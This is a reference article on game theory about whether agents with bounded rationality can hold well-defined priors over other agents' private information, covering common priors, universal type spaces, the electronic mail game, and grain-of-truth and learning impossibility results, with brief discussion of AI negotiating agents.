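# Can agents with bounded rationality hold well-defined priors over other agents' private information?

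## What a prior over private information is, and why the question arises

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other agents decide. Many such decisions involve private information, which one agent knows and the others do not. A seller knows the lowest price he would take, a firm knows its own costs, and a government knows whether it would carry out a threat. Game theorists usually model this by giving every agent a probability distribution over what the others might privately know or want. It is less clear whether an agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can have such a distribution, and in what sense.

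Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating over a machine that both know is worth 100 to the buyer. Only the seller knows his reservation price, the lowest price he will accept. For simplicity, suppose it is either 40 or 70. Game theorists say the seller has one of two types, low or high, where a type is a label that sums up an agent's private information, including its beliefs about the other agents. The buyer does not know the seller's type, but she has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, for each possibility, say 0.6 for the low type and 0.4 for the high type. Those two numbers are her prior, the probability distribution she starts from before she takes some piece of evidence into account.

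Now the seller lists the machine at 90. The buyer thinks a high-type seller would certainly ask that much, while a low-type seller would do so one time in four, as a bluff. Bayes' rule takes her from her prior to a posterior, the distribution she should have once she has seen the listing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps that are easy to follow here. Before the listing she had three possibilities in view: a low type who asks 90 (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15), a low type who asks less (0.45), and a high type who asks 90 (0.40). The listing is incompatible with a low type who asks less, so that credence drops to zero. She then scales up what remains by a common factor until it sums to 1:

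$$P(\text{low}\mid 90)=\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.40}\approx 0.27$$

Suppose she can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If she offers 70, either type accepts and she gains 30. If she offers 40, only the low type accepts, and she gains 60. Offering 40 is therefore better exactly when her credence in the low type is above one half. Updating on the listing changes her best offer from 40 to 70. But a buyer who started with a credence of 0.9 in the low type, saw the same listing and had the same opinion about bluffing would end up at about 0.69, and would still offer 40. Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior on evidence but does not determine the prior itself.

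### Bayesian games and the common prior

The buyer's "one time in four" was a guess about how low-type sellers behave, and it is not a stable one. A low-type seller who foresees that a listing of 90 brings an offer of 70 will list at 90 every time. But then the listing carries no information, the buyer's credence stays at 0.6, and she offers 40. Here things can settle: both types list at 90, the buyer offers 40 whatever the listing, and the seller accepts any offer that meets his reservation price. Neither side can gain by changing its own plan. (The high type never sells in this arrangement, although the machine is worth 30 more to the buyer than to him.)

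To work this out, though, the seller has to know that the buyer started at 0.6. If he thought she had started at 0.3, he would expect an offer of 70. So he needs a belief about her belief, she may need a belief about that, and so on.

The economist John Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress on private information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, used the example of two firms that compete on price. Neither firm knows its rival's costs, or how much its rival knows about the firm's own costs. Harsanyi replaced this situation with an equivalent one that begins with a lottery of four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees its own costs and what it has learned, and both know the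 joint probability distribution of all four events. A firm's beliefs about its rival's costs and beliefs then follow from conditioning that distribution on what the firm has seen, so nobody has to write down the infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs.

The general object is a Bayesian game. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions and a set of types for each player, payoffs $u_i$ that depend on everyone's actions and types, and for each type $t_i$ of player $i$ a belief $p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ about the types of the others. A strategy $s_i$ assigns an action to every type the player might turn out to be. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each type of each player does best given its beliefs about the other players' types and given their strategies. In symbols, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a$,

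$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(s_i(t_i),s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,u_i\big(a,s_{-i}(t_{-i}),t\big).$$

A common prior is a single distribution $p$ over all combinations of types, from which each player's belief follows by updating on that player's own type. The inequality above doesn't require one, so it is a further assumption. Harsanyi called $p$ the "basic probability distribution" and suggested picturing it through an outside observer who has exactly the information that all the players share and none of their private information. He also recognized that some sets of beliefs fit no such distribution, and extended the theory to cover them, but the common prior is the version that caught on. Lipman (2003) writes in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that virtually all of game theory and information economics uses it.

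With a common prior, a game of private information is like a card game in which players know the deck but can't see each other's hands, and the ordinary methods of game theory apply. The assumption also constrains the modeller, who must explain any disagreement between agents by a difference in what they have seen, and can't explain odd behaviour just by giving an agent an odd starting belief.

Lipman gives a small example of what a common prior rules out. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives probability 2/3 to the lower value, so expects a value of 4/3. A second person gives it probability 1/3, so expects 5/3. Neither has any private evidence, and each knows exactly what the other thinks. Both would be glad to trade at 3/2, and both know this. Two traders who share a common prior and care only about expected value can never have common knowledge that both expect to gain from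 such a trade, where common knowledge means that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Convenience is little reason to think real agents are like this. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their probabilities. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) reports a more direct objection, that in a complex and changing world it is unclear where the prior comes from or why two agents would share it.

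### Agents that cannot do all the sums

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of computation, memory or time. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term in the 1950s, wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Simon's definition in *Rationality, bounded* (2008) covers limits of both knowledge and computation. A Bayesian agent can represent missing knowledge with a prior, but limited computation is a more serious problem, because an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability has to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it is already certain of.

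The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The buyer of the machine can be in the same position if the seller's published accounts determine his reservation price, but only after a week of analysis. She has all the information she needs, so a perfect Bayesian in her place would know the price. She is still reasonably unsure of it, and the standard theory doesn't allow for that kind of uncertainty.

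A simpler difficulty is the number of possible types. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a seller give more than a billion of them, and no buyer considers each one. If she has a prior over them at all, it is in some compressed or implicit form.

### The question for artificial agents

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) applied the question to AI. Clifton imagined several developers, each deploying AI systems to act on its behalf. These systems will have private information about their payoffs and technological capabilities, and will interact in high-stakes situations. Clifton thought we could not expect systems from different developers to share a prior, or even to know one another's priors, unless the developers coordinated. Clifton warned that mismatched priors can lead to very bad outcomes, for instance when one side carries out a threat because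 the two sides disagreed about how credible it was.

Coordinating on a prior sounds strange, because a prior is what an agent believes, and it is unclear how that could change without new evidence. Clifton raised this objection and replied that an agent may have several reasonable priors to choose from, especially if its rationality is bounded and its "beliefs" are only implicit, as a complicated property of a neural network, for example. Clifton expected this to apply particularly to beliefs about other agents' private information, because an agent learns so little about that information from observation.

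Clifton offered that reply as plausible in a few lines of a short post. It combines several claims, including two that could each be true without the other. One is that many priors are reasonable, which depends on what evidence and reason allow. The other is that a network's beliefs are some complicated property of it, which depends on what the network is like inside.

### Three meanings of "well-defined"

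It helps to pull these apart. The division below is this reference's own, and the works discussed so far do not draw it. To call an agent's prior over private information well-defined could mean any of the following:

- (a) The belief can be stated without contradiction.
- (b) There is a fact about which prior the agent has.
- (c) Evidence or reason singles out one prior as the correct one.

Suppose the buyer is a short computer program with the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 in a file and Bayes' rule in its code. Its belief is consistent, and anyone can find out which prior it has by opening the file. Suppose a second program's file contains 0.9 and 0.1 instead. Neither program has any record of sellers like this one, and nothing else favours one file over the other, so senses (a) and (b) hold for both programs but (c) fails. Given the same listing of 90, the programs will make different offers, and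 it is hard to point to a mistake in either.

Sense (c) can also hold where (b) fails. Suppose a trade register shows that 600 of the last 1,000 sellers of such machines would have taken 40, and the present seller is picked from that register at random. Almost everybody would agree that the buyer's credence in the low type, before any listing, should be 0.6. Suppose also that the buyer is now a neural network. It answers 0.6 when asked how likely the low type is, and also 0.6 when asked, in different words, how likely the high type is. It then offers 70, as a buyer with a credence below one half would. Perhaps the network has no real credence in the low type, and anyone who claims that the offer or one of the answers reveals one would need an argument for choosing it over the others.

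Sense (a) is no problem when the buyer is uncertain only about a price. It becomes a problem when she is uncertain about the seller's whole type, because his type includes his beliefs about her, and those may include his beliefs about her beliefs about him. Such a circular description may not refer to anything. If it doesn't, no agent has or ought to have a belief about the seller's whole type, so (b) and (c) fail along with (a). The buyer could still have a definite and well-supported credence about the price.

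Experimenters who study bargaining between language models usually supply the prior. In the basic set-up, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026 version) describes, a buyer and a seller exchange offers, and each has a reservation price hidden from the other. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the buyer's instructions include the words "Your prior on the seller's reservation price is", followed by a uniform distribution over a range. The supplier in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) receives a probability that the buyer is a high-demand type. Along with its moves, it must write down its belief about the buyer in a field the buyer cannot see.

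Instructions like these settle (a) but not (b), because a prompt is an input to the network, and someone still has to check whether the agent's offers fit the stated distribution. The formal model in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) gives a negotiating agent a belief state over its opponent's types, which an update rule computes from the negotiation history, and treats that rule as part of the agent. A reader can find the rule in the code of a rule-based program, but a language model may have no such rule.

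A stated prior can be wrong. The models in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) were told that the seller's cost and the buyer's value were independent draws, each uniform from 20 to 100. But in every case the paper reports, the buyer's value was above the seller's cost. A buyer with a value of 30 would therefore always have faced a cost below 30, even though the prior in its instructions implied a seven-in-eight chance that the cost was above 30.

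## How beliefs about other agents' beliefs can be defined without circularity

The worry that beliefs about another agent's whole type are circular came up in the comments on Clifton's post. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarizing the post for a newsletter, argued there that two agents can't both have full Bayesian beliefs about each other. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agent A has a full Bayesian belief about agent B, that is, a probability for every way B might be.
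2. B's beliefs are part of how B is, and B has a full Bayesian belief about A.
3. So A has a belief about a belief about A, and therefore a Bayesian belief about itself.
4. That is impossible.

Shah later softened the last step to "usually impossible", and gave no argument for it. Presumably the worry is that a full picture of A would have to contain A's picture of B, which would contain another picture of A, and so on forever.

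Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that game theorists have a standard way to avoid this. They give every agent a belief over one shared set of possible worlds, where each world specifies the outside facts and the memory states of all the agents. What A believes B believes then follows from the two agents' beliefs about worlds. Clifton took this to be the familiar common prior, but Dennis answered that the agents need to share only the set of possible worlds. If their priors differ, beliefs about beliefs can nest arbitrarily deep, but each is still well-defined.

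### Two agents with different priors

A small example shows that Dennis was right. Suppose Ann and Bob are each of high or low type, and each knows only their own type. That makes four possible worlds, and the two start with different priors over them:

| Ann | Bob | Ann's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| high | low | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| low | high | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| low | low | 0.4 | 0.25 |

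Ann updates on her own type. If she is high, her credence that Bob is high is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and if she is low, it is 0.2. Bob learns nothing about Ann's type from his own, so his credence that she is high is 0.5 either way.

High Bob assigns probability 0.5 to Ann being high, in which case her belief about him is 0.8, and 0.5 to her being low, in which case it is 0.2. Low Bob would have the same beliefs about her, so Ann is certain of what Bob thinks she thinks. Bob is certain that she is certain, and the beliefs at every higher level are also certain.

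No common prior could produce these beliefs. To match Bob's, it would have to give high-high the same probability as low-high, and high-low the same as low-low. To match Ann's, high-high would have to be four times as likely as high-low, and low-low four times as likely as low-high. Writing the worlds as HH, HL, LH and LL, with Ann's type first,

$$p(HH)=4\,p(HL)=4\,p(LL)=16\,p(LH)=16\,p(HH),$$

which holds only if every probability is zero.

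Step 3 of Shah's argument does go through here: high Ann has a belief about Ann. She gives probability 1 to being high and to holding 0.8 about Bob. Theorists usually treat self-belief this way. For Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, a player's belief about her own belief puts all its weight on a single point, and Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, adopts as axioms that every agent is certain of its own degrees of belief. So the step that fails is the fourth. Ann's belief about herself is trivial, and the table doesn't have to contain a copy of itself. (Things are harder if Ann has to predict Bob by simulating his reasoning while he simulates hers, but that is a problem about computing power.)

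The calculation assumed that Bob knows Ann's prior. If he doesn't, we can add types. Suppose Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to have the prior in the table or a uniform one like his own, whatever her type. Ann now has four types instead of two, because each type now also specifies which prior she started from. High Bob gives 0.25 to her assigning a probability of 0.8, 0.25 to her assigning 0.2 and 0.5 to her assigning 0.5. If Ann in turn is unsure what odds Bob gives to her two priors, Bob needs more types as well, and it isn't obvious that this process ever ends.

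### The universal type space

To see whether it does, we can build the levels one at a time. Let $S$ be the set of basic facts the players are uncertain about, which game theorists call states of nature, and let $\Delta(X)$ be the set of probability distributions over $X$. Ann's first-order belief $\mu^1$ is a distribution over $S$. Her second-order belief $\mu^2$ is a joint distribution over $S$ and Bob's first-order belief. It has to be joint because she may think, say, that Bob is more suspicious of her when he is high. In general, set

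$$X_0=S,\qquad X_n=X_{n-1}\times\Delta(X_{n-1}),$$

so that her belief of order $n+1$ is a member of $\Delta(X_n)$. These beliefs together are her belief hierarchy. Each level refers only to levels below it, so there is no circle anywhere in the construction.

The levels also have to agree with one another. If high Ann's first-order belief gives 0.8 to Bob being high, her second-order belief can't give a total of 0.6 to the various combinations of Bob being high and Bob thinking this or that. Formally, if she takes her belief of order $n+1$ and ignores what it adds about the top level, she must recover her belief of order $n$:

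$$\operatorname{marg}_{X_{n-1}}\mu^{n+1}=\mu^{n}.$$

A Harsanyi type encodes a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs in one object. A type space gives each player a set of types, $T_a$ for Ann and $T_b$ for Bob. It assigns each of Ann's types a single distribution over $S\times T_b$, and each of Bob's a distribution over $S\times T_a$. Ann's first-order belief is what her type's distribution implies about $S$. Replacing each of Bob's types in that distribution with its first-order belief gives Ann's second-order belief, and higher orders follow in the same way. Ann's types refer to Bob's and Bob's refer to Ann's, but this isn't circular because the types they refer to are only labels.

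Every type therefore yields a hierarchy. Theorists also want a type space that includes every possible type. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, explains that any particular type space might leave out types that matter, and that if a bigger space always existed, nobody could specify what "all possible types" were. A universal type space is one into which every other type space maps in a unique way that preserves beliefs. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that such a space exists when the set of states of nature is compact, as every finite set is, and the functions involved are continuous. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved it in 1993 under different topological conditions, which also allow the whole real line. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved it in 1998 without topological assumptions.

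Gossner and Veiel (2026) point out in *Strategic Type Spaces* that types in the Mertens-Zamir space correspond one-to-one with beliefs about nature and the other players' types. So "the seller's whole type" refers to a point in this space, and a buyer can have a probability distribution over such points. The buyer's prior is therefore "well-defined" in sense (a) in the ordinary case.

The proofs have to combine infinitely many levels into one belief about the other player's entire hierarchy, and this step can fail. Heifetz found a consistent sequence of finite levels that extends to the first infinite level in at least two ways if probabilities need to add up only over finite collections of events, which is all that Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice guarantee. Pintér proves, without using topology, that every hierarchy is a type under a particular definition of a hierarchy. That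 definition excludes a consistent hierarchy, built earlier by Heifetz and Samet, that is not a type.

### Beliefs that no model can contain

Some stronger demands are impossible to meet. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler describe beliefs without probabilities. Each of Ann's states comes with a set of Bob's states that she considers possible. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state she considers possible. She *assumes* it if it is true in exactly those states, which makes it her strongest belief about him.

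Suppose Ann and Bob have three states each. There are seven non-empty sets of Bob's states, but Ann's states can represent at most three of them, so at least four possible assumptions about Bob are missing. Giving Ann more states would fix that, but then Bob would need more states to represent the possible assumptions about her. By Cantor's theorem, any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members, so no model can include every assumption that Ann and Bob could make about each other.

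One might reply that the players only need to be able to assume things they can describe. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that this is still too much if their language includes first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". The trouble comes from a sentence like this one:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she must think his assumption is right. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she must think his assumption is wrong after all. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

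This theorem comes closest to vindicating Shah, who thought that one agent could have a full belief about the other but that both could not. Brandenburger and Keisler also show that Ann can have a state for every assumption about Bob, provided that Bob doesn't need one for every assumption about Ann. But the theorem is about beliefs missing from a model, and it doesn't make the beliefs in the model any less definite. The beliefs in the table for Ann and Bob are well defined, even though the table leaves out nearly everything two people could think about each other.

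The paradox doesn't arise if the players can express "believes" but not "assumes". If they keep both words but give up "not", there are models in which they can assume everything they can say.

For probabilities, the corresponding restriction is on which sets of worlds are measurable, meaning that they have a probability. Heifetz and Samet showed in 1998 that no universal space exists for models of knowledge. Meier adapted their example to probabilities that need only be finitely additive, and proved that no universal type space exists if every set of worlds must be measurable. The result holds even with two players and two states of nature. It probably doesn't matter for a bounded agent, which can describe only a tiny fraction of those sets.

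Dennis's condition that the agents agree on the set of possibilities is a more practical limit. Clifton acknowledged in a footnote that agents may have different models of the game as well as different priors, and pointed to the literature on hypergames, which studies that situation. Suppose Bob might be bargaining on behalf of a client who will match any offer, and this has never occurred to Ann. She has no credence in this possibility, not even zero, and Bayes' rule can't add a world to her list. An outside modeller can still describe the situation with a larger set of worlds, and so can Bob, who may have a definite belief about Ann's narrower view. But Ann can't form a belief about the part of Bob's thinking that concerns his client.

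### What a bounded agent can keep

The full hierarchy quickly becomes complex. With two states of nature, a first-order belief is a single number between 0 and 1, but a second-order belief is a distribution over the states of nature and all such numbers. Rounding the probabilities doesn't help much. Zhou studied a language with finitely many basic facts and probability values. It allows only finitely many complete descriptions of belief for one agent, but as many as there are real numbers for two, because statements about each other's beliefs keep creating new distinctions.

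An infinite hierarchy doesn't always need infinite storage. Eight numbers generated every level of Ann's and Bob's beliefs, and an agent that stores a small type space can compute whichever level it needs. Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who called such a hierarchy "a chain of implications" and denied that it represents steps in anyone's actual reasoning. The harder case is an agent that can't tell the types in its type space apart.

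Experimental economists often use level-k models here. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. According to *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), these models capture laboratory behaviour that standard equilibrium analysis misses, such as bidders' failure to take into account that the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize.

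*Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) instead limits the events to which a player can assign a probability. In one example, the state of nature is high or low, and Ann is certain that Bob is one of two types. Both types believe the state is high, but one thinks Ann agrees and the other thinks she believes it is low. Ann assigns probability 1 to the pair but does not assign a probability to either type separately. She therefore has a definite belief about what Bob thinks of the state, but none about what he thinks she believes. Assigning 0.5 to each type would be wrong, because it would give her a belief about what he thinks she believes.

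This makes depth of reasoning depend on the topic. In an example from Kets's 2012 paper, two people sitting across a table can see that they have eye contact. Each believes that they have it, believes that the other believes it, and so on without limit, even if neither could follow a sentence with five nested beliefs about the price of some good. The eye contact is a public event, meaning that whenever they believe they have it, they believe that they both believe it. All the higher levels of belief therefore reduce to a single low-level event that both can think about.

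A player of finite depth can't in general be treated as an ordinary Bayesian whose higher levels of belief happen not to matter. This works in some games, for instance when each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. But Kets proves that however one fills in the missing levels, there is a game in which the ordinary Bayesians have an equilibrium that the limited players don't. Suppose two of Bob's types have the same first-order belief but act differently because their second-order beliefs differ. If Ann can't assign probabilities to them separately, she has no expected payoff to maximize. In some games, this leaves the limited players with no equilibrium.

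### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game is the standard demonstration that very high levels of beliefs about beliefs can matter. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49, the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. With simplified payoffs, A always yields 0, while B yields 2 if conditions are good and the other player also chooses B, and −4 otherwise. B is then worth choosing only if a player is at least two-thirds sure that conditions are good and the other player will choose B.

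Only Lizzi learns the conditions. If they are good, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which confirms it. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Any given message is lost with probability 0.01. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent.

- If Lizzi's computer sent none, conditions are bad and she chooses A.
- If Joanna's sent none, either conditions are bad (0.51) or Lizzi's first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Bad conditions are about a hundred times as likely, so Joanna chooses A.
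- If Lizzi's sent exactly one, she knows conditions are good, but no confirmation came. Either her message got lost or Joanna's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 1/1.99 ≈ 0.503, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Lizzi can be at most 0.497 sure that Joanna will choose B, which isn't enough, so she chooses A.

The same argument then applies to Joanna with one message, to Lizzi with two, and so on up. Both should still choose A even after fifty messages each, when each knows that conditions are good and that the other knows it, through dozens of levels.

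Now suppose the high levels are cut off, so that each player notices only whether her count is 0, 1, 2 or "three or more". If Lizzi sees "three or more", she is 99% sure that Joanna does too, and if Joanna sees it, she is certain that Lizzi does. Choosing B on "three or more" and A otherwise is now an equilibrium, and under good conditions both players choose B about 95% of the time. Always choosing A is still an equilibrium. It would be enough for Joanna alone to lump the high counts together, since the argument for A depends on every step. Kets (2011), in *Bounded reasoning and higher-order uncertainty*, likewise found that finite depth can make efficient coordination possible in this game.

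Whether an agent can safely ignore high levels of beliefs about beliefs depends on the game. Once the buyer of the machine had a credence about the reservation price, she could make her final offer without beliefs about beliefs, but the seller needed them to choose his listing price. In the electronic mail game, there is no level above which a player can safely ignore beliefs, because at each message count the right action depends on what the other player does at the count below.

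This suggests keeping only the distinctions that matter in the game being played. *Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types* (Cianciaruso and Germano, 2011) merges types whose beliefs agree up to a chosen level, which usually gives a smaller type space. But ignoring beliefs above a fixed level can change the outcome, as the electronic mail game shows. Gossner and Veiel avoid choosing a level. They follow a type's reasoning in rounds, each time keeping only the actions that are a best reply to some belief compatible with what survived the previous round. The set of surviving actions can only shrink, so it changes a limited number of times, although arbitrarily many rounds can pass before a change.

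For any finite game, with or without a common prior, some machine with finitely many internal states provably generates all the possible sequences of surviving actions. In one example, which resembles the electronic mail game, the machine needs only two states: "both actions survive" and "only the safe action survives".

An agent that faces one known game can therefore discard almost all of the hierarchy and still work out which actions survive this kind of reasoning. The theorem doesn't cover Bayesian Nash equilibrium, however, and a finite machine may still be large. Which distinctions are safe to discard also depends on the game, so an agent that will face many games can't discard them all in advance.

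## Whether a learner's prior can include rivals as capable as itself

A belief about a rival's type helps an agent choose an action only if the agent also knows what each type would do. Bayesian Nash equilibrium assumes that every player knows the others' strategies, which specify what each type does. But an agent that meets an unfamiliar rival doesn't know the rival's strategy, so the strategy is then part of the rival's private information.

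Suppose Ann and Bob play a game repeatedly. A strategy is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every possible history of play. Ann can start with a prior over Bob's possible strategies, update it on his actions, and always do what is best by her current beliefs. She is then following a single strategy, even if she keeps changing her mind, because the rule covers how she reacts to what she sees. But Bob's prior may exclude that strategy, and if Bob learns in the same way, Ann's prior may exclude his.

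### The grain of truth condition

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) retells a 1993 example by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in which neither player's prior rules out the other player.

The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Ann is sure that Bob will cooperate until some deadline and then defect forever, unless she defects first, in which case he will defect forever from the next round. She has some credence in each possible deadline, including "never".

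Once either of them has defected, Ann expects Bob to defect forever, so she should too. She only has to decide when to defect first. If she is nearly sure that his deadline is round 10, she should defect from round 9, which gets her 5 instead of 3 in that round and doesn't reduce her later payoffs. If she thinks he will probably never defect, and she cares enough about the future, she should never defect either. Whatever her prior, her best strategy is to have a deadline of her own. So if Bob thinks about her as she thinks about him, he has given some credence to the strategy she actually follows.

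This is the grain of truth condition, which requires each player's prior to give positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. Kalai and Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which all players see every action. They proved that if the condition holds and each player always best-responds to her beliefs, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is, with probability 1, a round after which the probabilities of future play are ε-close to those of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In the example, Ann and Bob end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs, because each has a prior directly over what the other will do.

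A tiny grain is enough because of how Bayes' rule works. If Ann gives credence $w$ to Bob's actual strategy, then the probability she gives in advance to any history is at least $w$ times its true probability. Bad forecasts tend to lower that ratio, but it can never fall below $w$. Let $D_t$ be the relative entropy between the true probabilities of Bob's action in round $t$ and Ann's forecast of it, a standard measure of error that is zero only for a perfect forecast. Then

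$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} D_t\Big]\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million, Ann's expected errors add up to at most 20 bits over an infinite game, so they must approach zero.

The example fails once the players' priors also include tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*). Suppose Ann has defected and Bob has defected in reply. If he might be playing tit-for-tat, she may do better by cooperating again to see whether he does too. A strategy that does this is neither a deadline strategy nor tit-for-tat, so Bob's prior gives it no probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same set.

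### Why a wider prior does not help

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) gives an example with matching pennies. In each round, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the pennies match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Each thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round, and gives each possibility some credence. Ann's prior lets her learn any of these three strategies. If Bob always shows heads, for example, she will soon expect heads. But none of the three is a best response to such a prior. Ann does better by adapting, for instance by showing in every later round whatever Bob showed in the first, and Bob does better by always showing the opposite of what Ann showed first.

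Suppose both start with heads. After that, Ann always shows heads and Bob always shows tails, so she loses every round. She never finds out why, because Bob's one heads followed by tails rules out both "always heads" and "always tails". She therefore becomes certain that he is tossing a coin, and against a coin toss every action is equally good. She follows Bayes' rule throughout and never chooses an action she believes is worse than the alternative.

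In Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, the problem turns out to be general. Take, for each player, the set of strategies that the other player considers possible. We would like these sets to have three properties:

- **Learnability.** If both players follow strategies from the sets, each comes to forecast the other's next action accurately in nearly all rounds.
- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a strategy that is as close as we like to a best response to that player's beliefs.
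- **Diversity.** The sets contain simple variants of their members. If Ann's set contains a deterministic strategy, Bob's contains one that translates its choices, say by showing tails whenever hers shows heads. And for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only picks actions to which the original gives at least some minimum probability.

Any set of strategies defined by a standard limit on complexity is diverse in this sense. Examples are all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds and all strategies that a computer program could carry out.

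Nachbar proved that in a large class of games no beliefs have all three properties. However patient the players are, the theorem covers games in which the most a player can guarantee herself with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff her rival can hold her to. In matching pennies these figures are −1 and 0. Rock-paper-scissors also qualifies, as does battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem extends to every game in which neither has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the rival does. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is such an action.

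The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Take any deterministic strategy for Ann. Bob can follow the same rule to work out what she will do next, and then choose the action that is worst for her. In matching pennies this twin beats her in every round. If Ann could learn to predict the twin, she would see that she was going to keep losing and would change course, so her strategy would not be a best response. A strategy of hers can be optimal, then, only if her beliefs prevent her from learning to predict its twin. But by diversity the twin is in Bob's set, and by learnability she can learn to predict everything in that set. Randomising doesn't rescue her, because if a randomised strategy is optimal, so are the deterministic strategies it mixes. (In a game that both players win only by doing different things, the evil twin is an identical twin. Two copies of one deterministic rule fail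 in every round.)

This matters for bounded agents because complexity is likely to limit their priors. Suppose Ann's prior covers every strategy for matching pennies that looks back at most ten rounds. To work out which strategy she faces and exploit it, she has to look back more than ten rounds. If Bob reasons as she does, he also looks back more than ten rounds, so her prior leaves him out. Extending her prior to a hundred rounds doesn't help, because the best response then needs an even longer memory. Each player is in effect certain of being the more sophisticated one. Settling for approximately best responses doesn't solve the problem either, as Nachbar showed in the later paper.

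Ann could instead let her prior range over all possible strategies, but then she cannot learn to predict all of them. Whatever method she uses to forecast Bob, he has a strategy of showing tails whenever she thinks heads more likely than not, and heads otherwise. Against that strategy, her forecast is off by at least one half in every round.

Nachbar allows that players may predict each other correctly. If Ann and Bob start in a Nash equilibrium, each certain of the other's strategy, their beliefs are learnable and consistent, but they have nothing to learn. Being open-minded does not alone guarantee that they will reach that point.

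### Rivals with private payoffs

In these games the players are unsure only of each other's strategies. Foster and Young make the payoffs private as well in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Ann and Bob play matching pennies once a day for treats. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, she buys him a coke, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of the treats.

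Suppose first that they care only about today. If Ann is fairly sure that Bob will show tails, she will certainly show tails. If Bob is good at predicting her, he expects this and will certainly show heads, so her forecast was wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. If Bob thinks Ann will show heads with probability $p$, he is indifferent when

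$$p\,u(\text{buy cone})+(1-p)\,u(\text{eat chips})=p\,u(\text{drink coke})+(1-p)\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

Bob's forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the record of play so far. Only finitely many records of any given length are possible, so $p$ has only finitely many possible values on any given day. If his tastes are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that they ever satisfy the equation exactly is zero.

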